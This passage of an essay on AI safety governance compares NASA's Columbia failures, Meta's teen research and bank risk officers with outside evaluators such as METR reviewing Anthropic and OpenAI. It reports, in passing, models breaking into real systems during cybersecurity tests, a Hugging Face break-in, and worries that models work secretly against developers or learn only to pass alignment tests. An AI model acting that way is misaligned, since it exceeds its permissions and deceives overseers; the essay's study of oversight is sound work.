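Giving someone the job of objecting is therefore not enough. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters in several industries, warns that an "official dissident" who lacks independence, information, protection or influence may only give the appearance of scrutiny. It also cites experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when others saw the objections as a formality.

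Columbia was already in orbit, so the engineers needed the power to investigate rather than the power to stop a launch. An AI safety team is in a similar position if it has to ask a product manager for computing time, or for a version of the model that matches what customers will use. If the manager refuses, the team may never have a finding to report.

### How much of this is hindsight

The managers' decisions look worse to people who know how the flight ended. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one. On 27 January, several engineers at Johnson told their manager they agreed the flight was in no danger, though most structural engineers there still wanted the pictures. Furniss, a journalist at FlightGlobal, reported during the investigation that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. NASA engineers later worked out that the shuttle Atlantis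 might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had acted early in the flight.

Reviewers had already made this criticism of NASA's structure in 1990, 1999 and 2002, so it doesn't depend on hindsight. But in 1996 an advisory panel concluded that handing much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks.

It's harder to tell whether dependence caused the accident. Warwick, also at FlightGlobal, notes that NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. The cuts could have weakened the safety offices and, separately, pushed managers to take more risks. Even an independent safety office might have been too small to notice the danger.

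### An authority with no schedule to keep

Managers of NASA's space shuttle programme were responsible for costs and the launch schedule, but they controlled the technical requirements too and could waive them. NASA kept a list of 4,222 components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three quarters, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

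The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to move these powers to an independent technical authority. The authority would set technical standards that only it could waive, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The headquarters safety office, with its own funding, would take charge of the shuttle programme's safety staff. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

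The power to define an anomaly could have mattered. In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket on another shuttle. The programme had always classed foam loss from that area as an in-flight anomaly, but this time it made the problem an ordinary "action", due after the next launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar power when it's unclear whether the company's framework covers a model.

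The board based its proposal partly on the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. In that programme, the people who own the technical requirements are separate from those who manage cost and schedule. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the figures came from a briefing at the corporation's own forum, and the two sets of launches may have used different rockets and had different budgets.

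An organisation under pressure can also bypass a good safety system. The Navy started a strict programme for checking submarine hulls after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. According to Kroll and colleagues, the Navy later cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine Scorpion to get it back to sea sooner during the Cold War. The Navy lost the Scorpion in 1968.

NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, promised to comply fully with the board's recommendations (PBS, 2003). An article on SpaceRef argued that NASA should first have studied what the recommendations would involve, and then ranked them against the risks it was already tracking. Because NASA's budget was limited, a repair the board had recommended could easily displace one that would have reduced the danger more.

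NASA did create a technical authority, under its chief engineer. In 2006 the chief engineer and O'Connor, the safety official who had deferred to managers in 2003, both recommended against a shuttle launch because more foam might come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator by then, overruled them, and the shuttle returned safely. This was a clear improvement on 2003, because the objection reached the top in time and everyone knew who had accepted the risk. But the two officials could still only advise on the final decision.

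The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, without losing another crew. This is weak evidence that the changes worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 shuttle flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 67% chance of completing 22 more safely.

### Meta's research on teenagers

NASA lost its own astronauts, but a company may care less about a danger to people outside it. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, internal researchers studied harm to users but did not control the products.

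In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed some of this research. She testified that the researchers had found significant effects of Instagram's algorithms on the mental health of teenage girls, and that the company had systematically ignored such findings. Kroll and colleagues treat the case as an example of a culture that discourages bad news, and note that Meta's chief operating officer had named her conference room "Only Good News". The name may have been a joke, and it is much weaker evidence than a record of what managers did with each finding.

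Meta replied that the press had misrepresented the research, much of which asked teenagers how they felt. If the company was right, part of the problem may have been the first of the four links, the soundness of the finding. Outsiders also saw only the documents an employee had chosen to take with her, and these may have left out cases where product teams took the researchers' advice.

Dozens of American states sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users, and litigation continued into 2026. Lawsuits like these can give managers a financial reason to heed research about people outside the company, but they can also make that research a legal risk, because a lawyer may see an unwelcome finding as evidence that the company knew about a harm. The company can then fix the product or stop asking its researchers such questions. An AI developer will also be tempted to stop asking unless the law requires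 it to test its models.

### Risk officers at American banks

Investigators rarely examine organisations where nothing went wrong, so they can't easily tell whether strong control units prevent disasters. Banks allow a better comparison because they all have risk departments, some with much more power than others, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit all the banks at once.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2013. The 72 companies held 78% of the assets in the American banking system at the end of 2007. From their public filings, the researchers built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. It had six parts:

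- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

The researchers measured danger by what they called tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. The average fall was 4.7%.

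Companies with stronger risk management had smaller falls on bad days. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself in different years between 1995 and 2010. A risk-management index one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, equivalent to the average fall on a bad day dropping from 4.7% to about 4.1%. When they compared different companies with each other, the difference was only 5.4%.

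During the crisis, companies whose index had been one standard deviation higher beforehand had about 11% lower tail risk. They also had fewer bad loans, and their return on assets was higher by 89% of the crisis-year average. That percentage is probably so large because the average was small in those years. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the exact size of these differences, because the results compare different companies during one unusual period.

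Some results were less favourable to risk managers. Companies with stronger risk management at first seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled more fully for company size. These companies' share returns were better only in the crisis years.

No single appointment seemed to be enough either. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight was significantly linked to tail risk on its own. Only 40% of the companies had a chief risk officer in 1994, but by 2008 all of them did, including those with heavy losses. Ellul and Yerramilli had considered that banks might appoint risk managers merely to satisfy their supervisors, which Meyer and Rowan would have called decoupling.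 The index seems to have been informative because it measured signs of power as well as whether the job existed.

A cautious bank might lend carefully and also hire a powerful risk officer, who would then get credit for the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this worry. Banks that had done badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in later years, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. A bank's attitude to risk seems hard to change, even after a painful loss.

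Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the two explanations by predicting the later strength of each bank's risk management from changes at its peers. They used the average change at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, when many banks strengthened their risk management. A bank's own caution can't explain what its peers did. Banks with stronger predicted risk management still had lower tail risk, which suggests that risk management itself made a difference. But that conclusion holds only if the peers' changes had no other connection with the bank's later losses, and banks of similar size may have faced the same regulators or entered the same markets.

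Ellul and Yerramilli thought both explanations were partly true. Ellul's later review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), found limited evidence that a bank's overall governance determines how strong its risk function is, so the boards that most need a powerful risk officer may be the least likely to appoint one.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whom the risk officer reported to. They compared data on 372 American banks from 2006, the last full year before the crisis, with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and their return on equity over 2007 and 2008. Only about 85 of the banks, mostly the larger ones, published enough detail to show the reporting line.

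Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better in the crisis than the others, by both measures. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had significantly worse share returns. Aebi and colleagues think the two executives' interests conflict, because the chief executive wants growth and the risk officer wants to limit the risks taken to achieve it.

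Most of the other measures of risk governance had no clear link to performance, including whether the bank had a separate risk committee and whether the risk officer sat on the executive board. Only 49 of the 372 banks had given the risk officer a seat on that board. Such a seat may bring less independence than it seems to if all the board's members still answer to the chief executive.

The reporting lines already existed in 2006, before the crisis, so simple reverse causation is unlikely. But a careful board might both ask to hear from the risk officer and turn down risky business, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good way to rule this out. Sabato worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, so he had a professional interest in showing that risk officers should have more power.

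Reporting directly to the board also helps only if the directors want to hear bad news. Aebi and colleagues cite two international studies, of 98 banks and 296 financial firms, in which companies with more independent or more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis. A study of about 300 American banks found the opposite. One explanation for the poor results is that these boards had pushed managers to earn more for shareholders, and the risks had looked worth taking at the time. An AI developer's directors could push managers in the same way if investors are pressing them for growth.

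The timing of these studies favours cautious banks, because the studies cover the crisis, when restraint was most valuable. Aebi and colleagues point out that before the crisis, banks with a strong risk officer could have earned lower returns for shareholders than other banks did. Someone who studied only 2005 might have concluded that these officers weren't worth their cost. An AI safety team could look equally wasteful for years before an accident showed that it was needed.

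### Agreeing on what counts as failure

Like the foresight studies, both bank studies measure results for the company and its shareholders, so they can't show whether a powerful safety team would protect people outside the company. Banks pass some losses on to others, since governments insure deposits and may rescue a bank that is too big to fail, but a strong risk officer mostly protects the bank from losses caused by its own risk-taking.

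Failures at NASA and the banks were also clear once they had happened, as when Columbia was lost or a bank's shares fell by half. AI developers have fewer clear measures of failure. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, investigators may never find out, or may disagree about how much the model helped. Researchers repeating Ellul and Yerramilli's bank study with AI developers could score each company's safety function, but they would struggle to find a numerical measure of failure to compare with the scores.

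An agreed measure also needs protection from pressure to change it. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, used its own models to test the bank and found that rising interest rates could hurt it badly. The warning was sound, but under pressure for growth the department changed a core assumption in the model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, its customers rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed.

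Kroll and colleagues argue that raising a concern makes a difference when the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive, so people don't have to argue the question again each time. OpenAI's written threshold for cybersecurity worked somewhat like this for GPT-6 Astra. AI developers could set more such limits before they train a model, when nobody yet has a release to protect. They would also need to decide who may grant exceptions. At NASA, the managers who had to meet the launch date held that power and used it more than 3,000 times.

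## Outside reviewers: what they see and what they can change

Safety staff who can't stop a release may still influence it if people outside the company learn what they found. Customers can go elsewhere, regulators can ask questions, and executives may not want to explain why they went ahead. This works only if outsiders see the evidence and can act on it before the decision is final.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

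The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model works against what its developers intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably couldn't do much harm in secret and that severe hidden faults were very unlikely. If it was wrong about the faults, it thought its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to limit the harm. The report runs to 186 pages, and Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

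Three METR researchers assessed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as fairly lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

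METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

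This looks like means-ends decoupling. Anthropic wrote the report, gave it to outsiders and let them criticise it, so nothing here suggests that staff ignored a rule. But such a report is meant to establish whether the models are safe, and METR doubted that it could. If an inspector agrees that a bridge is safe only because nothing heavier than a bicycle has crossed it, the conclusion may be correct, but it is little help to someone who plans to drive a lorry across next year. METR's main reason for agreeing with the report similarly gets weaker with each release, because Anthropic's models are becoming more capable.

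METR had reached similar conclusions before. In 2025, it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of that model's limited capabilities. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

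In November, METR again agreed that the risk from automated research had been low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could disagree with Anthropic in public but couldn't require it to do anything.

### What the reviews have changed

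Reviewers have clearly affected what Anthropic writes. After the May review, METR expected the company to revise its public report. There is no comparable evidence that a METR review has changed a release, and the timing makes such a change difficult. The October review appeared 67 days after a report that covered models only up to July, long after Anthropic had decided how to use those models.

Dealing with an outsider can also improve a company's own findings. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth in August while collecting transcripts to give to METR, in a set that their automated search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and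 found no other incident as serious. METR didn't need any authority over Anthropic to prompt this, because asking for the records was enough.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and testers can't learn this by talking to the model. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with an employee's access.

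Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this kind of access to six METR staff. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants outsiders to know nearly as much about its systems as it does, because it can't publish everything itself. It also supplied equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports but can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

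In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement covers a defined subject, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication. The table draws on that announcement, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

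| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff | Two reports; conditions on using what employees say |
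| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire's researchers and software, working within OpenAI | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

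Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, acknowledged that its access is not "employee-like". It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four reviewers seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That answer is reasonable for a first pilot, but the arrangement isn't what Altman had promised.

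The rules on conversations strongly affect whether Apollo can find out if managers listen to safety staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose a tester tells Apollo that she advised against a release and her manager set the advice aside. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo couldn't establish it independently, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of gossip, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that its managers ignored a warning. After the October dismissals, which Korbak blamed on his contacts with METR, a worried employee may not want to ask to be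 added to the list.

The four assessments at OpenAI examine models, tests and monitors, and none is mainly about how managers respond to advice. They can therefore help most with the first of the four links, the soundness of findings.

### What redaction leaves for readers

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used its access at the company to study how much AI was speeding up research there. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative because it wanted to avoid giving away information that could speed up other developers. This concern is legitimate and hard to avoid on this subject, because a good description of how a company speeds up its research also shows its rivals how to do the same.

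METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether the redactions mattered to its findings. It published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. That is much better than a report that looks complete but isn't. But METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which one fits best.

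Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Like Barez, she worries that training may only teach a model to pass the alignment tests. A financial auditor can compare accounts with agreed rules, but METR has to use judgment. Other researchers can't improve on that judgment if they can't see what it is based on.

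### Whether any of them can stop a release

None of the published terms allows an embedded evaluator to stop a release. Evaluators can report, advise and in some cases publish. OpenAI, for example, has said that outside assessments help inform its deployment decisions.

Publicity could put pressure on a company, but Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public therefore could not learn from Transluce about a serious fault in a model while OpenAI was still deciding whether to release it.

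Transluce can take disputes about its access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's full report without redactions. This helps with the second link because a chief executive can't keep the findings from the directors, but the directors aren't obliged to act on them.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. He thinks the standards of financial auditing might require METR to step aside. His conclusion that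 METR can't be a meaningful check goes too far, since METR has published several unwelcome judgments. He wrote before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, but his point about authority still holds.

The White House accord on advanced AI, which companies signed in September, includes assessment by outsiders and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Vellante (2026) notes in *The AI control gap* that the accord creates no public authority that can compel access or impose penalties.

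### A name, a date, a number and a stop

The best-developed proposal for filling the gap comes from outside the AI industry. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the action while this can still change the outcome. They must also be accountable for failing to do so. An evaluator who may only warn or publish doesn't have control in this sense.

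They want companies to answer three questions in public. Who inside can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? To count as an answer, a reply must contain four things:

- a named person who owns the decision, and not just a committee or a job title
- the date on which the arrangement came or will come into force
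- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened

OpenAI could cite the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra as a stop it has used. But it hasn't named the person who made that decision or published how many objections its managers accept, so it would currently fail the test. The researchers think the most informative figure is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed, and they don't treat the number of stops as a score.

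The names and numbers would come from a decision register. Before anyone acts on an important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or undo the decision. Later, it would add what happened. Besides releases, the register would cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

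Suppose a tester at an AI developer asks for a month's delay because a model helps people forge prescriptions. The head of product refuses and launches the model. An independent supervisor would read the full record of the dispute, including the tester's name and the reason for the refusal. The public would read only that someone had objected, that the head of product had overruled them, and what happened afterwards. The tester could object without risking her reputation because her name wouldn't be public. The head of product couldn't later say that nobody had warned him, because the objection would be on record.

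The supervisor would be a team inside the company with the authority to stop any action on a short published list, such as starting a very large training run or releasing a model above a stated capability level. A pooled fund would pay the team, and the person with the authority to stop these actions would not report to the chief executive. This goes well beyond METR's position at Anthropic. The researchers also cite Credit Suisse as a warning. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over the bank and worried about it for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

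As a first step, they ask companies only to publish. One company could do this alone without slowing down or revealing anything about its models. Stop authority would come later, through contracts once enough developers had signed, and eventually through law.

### Objections to the register

A large developer could probably manage the paperwork. If a release involved 300 recorded decisions and each entry took two hours, they would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks' work for one person. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that this would be harder for a small developer. They don't want the first company to bind itself alone, because delays would burden it much more than the paperwork.

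Confidentiality is a harder problem. A record of how a model fails could help an attacker, so the researchers would leave the evidence with the supervisor and publish a summary. But their plan doesn't introduce the supervisor until later. Until then, no outsider would read the full entries, and the company could describe a strong objection as a mild one. An embedded evaluator could check a sample of the entries in the meantime, if the company agreed to include this in the evaluator's scope.

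Naming people may also make them defensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients, and an executive could similarly hold back useful models. They would therefore judge the person by whether he or she weighed the evidence and answered the warning in writing, not by the outcome. This would help, but after a disaster the public will probably care more about the outcome.

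A register could easily become a box-ticking exercise too. Staff could write up a challenge after the decision, or a company could define the conditions for a stop so narrowly that they never apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect most companies to publish something fluent that nobody can check. Requiring a date and a number makes this harder but not impossible. Three of these researchers disclose an interest in companies adopting this kind of decision review, because they work on tools for it.

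### What ratings measure

Outside ratings are cheaper than embedded evaluators and let readers compare companies, but they depend mostly on what the companies publish. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* goes through OpenAI's disclosures and explains each point awarded. For example, OpenAI earned one point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can opt out. This information is useful, but a company could earn the point without listening to its safety staff.

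The December 2025 scoring of twelve safety frameworks is closer to a rating of safety governance, but it covered written commitments and predates both OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 and the embedded evaluators at both companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a small independent body, not yet founded, that would judge companies' answers against their four requirements and update its verdicts every six months. Its ratings would be more informative about influence, because companies would have to report how many decisions changed.

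### Lawsuits and the company's own stake

Courts can't usually review a release beforehand, but they can penalize a company for ignoring a warning. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court may reject these allegations. But whether harm was foreseeable depends partly on what people inside the company knew, so a case like this gives managers a reason to care about what their safety staff have put in writing.

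In the invented release example, a company facing a 20% chance of harm still expected to gain 40 by going ahead. Suppose it must also pay 600 in damages if the harm happens and a court finds that it ignored a written warning. If it expects to lose half of such cases, the release has an expected loss of 20, and the company should hold it back. If victims win only one case in ten because they rarely get hold of the warning, the company still expects to gain 28. Access to the records can therefore matter as much as the size of the award.

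Lawsuits can also discourage companies from keeping records. Meta's research on teenagers became a legal risk for the company, and a manager who fears the same outcome may ask testers to phone instead of writing. A compulsory decision register would make this harder, because a missing entry would itself be a breach. A company already in court would probably be reluctant to keep a voluntary one. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the first company to publish a register would bear "some administrative and reputational cost", but its lawyers would probably worry more about giving the next plaintiff a list of overridden warnings. A company is therefore more likely to keep a complete register if the law requires it or gives some protection to companies that record objections honestly and answer them.
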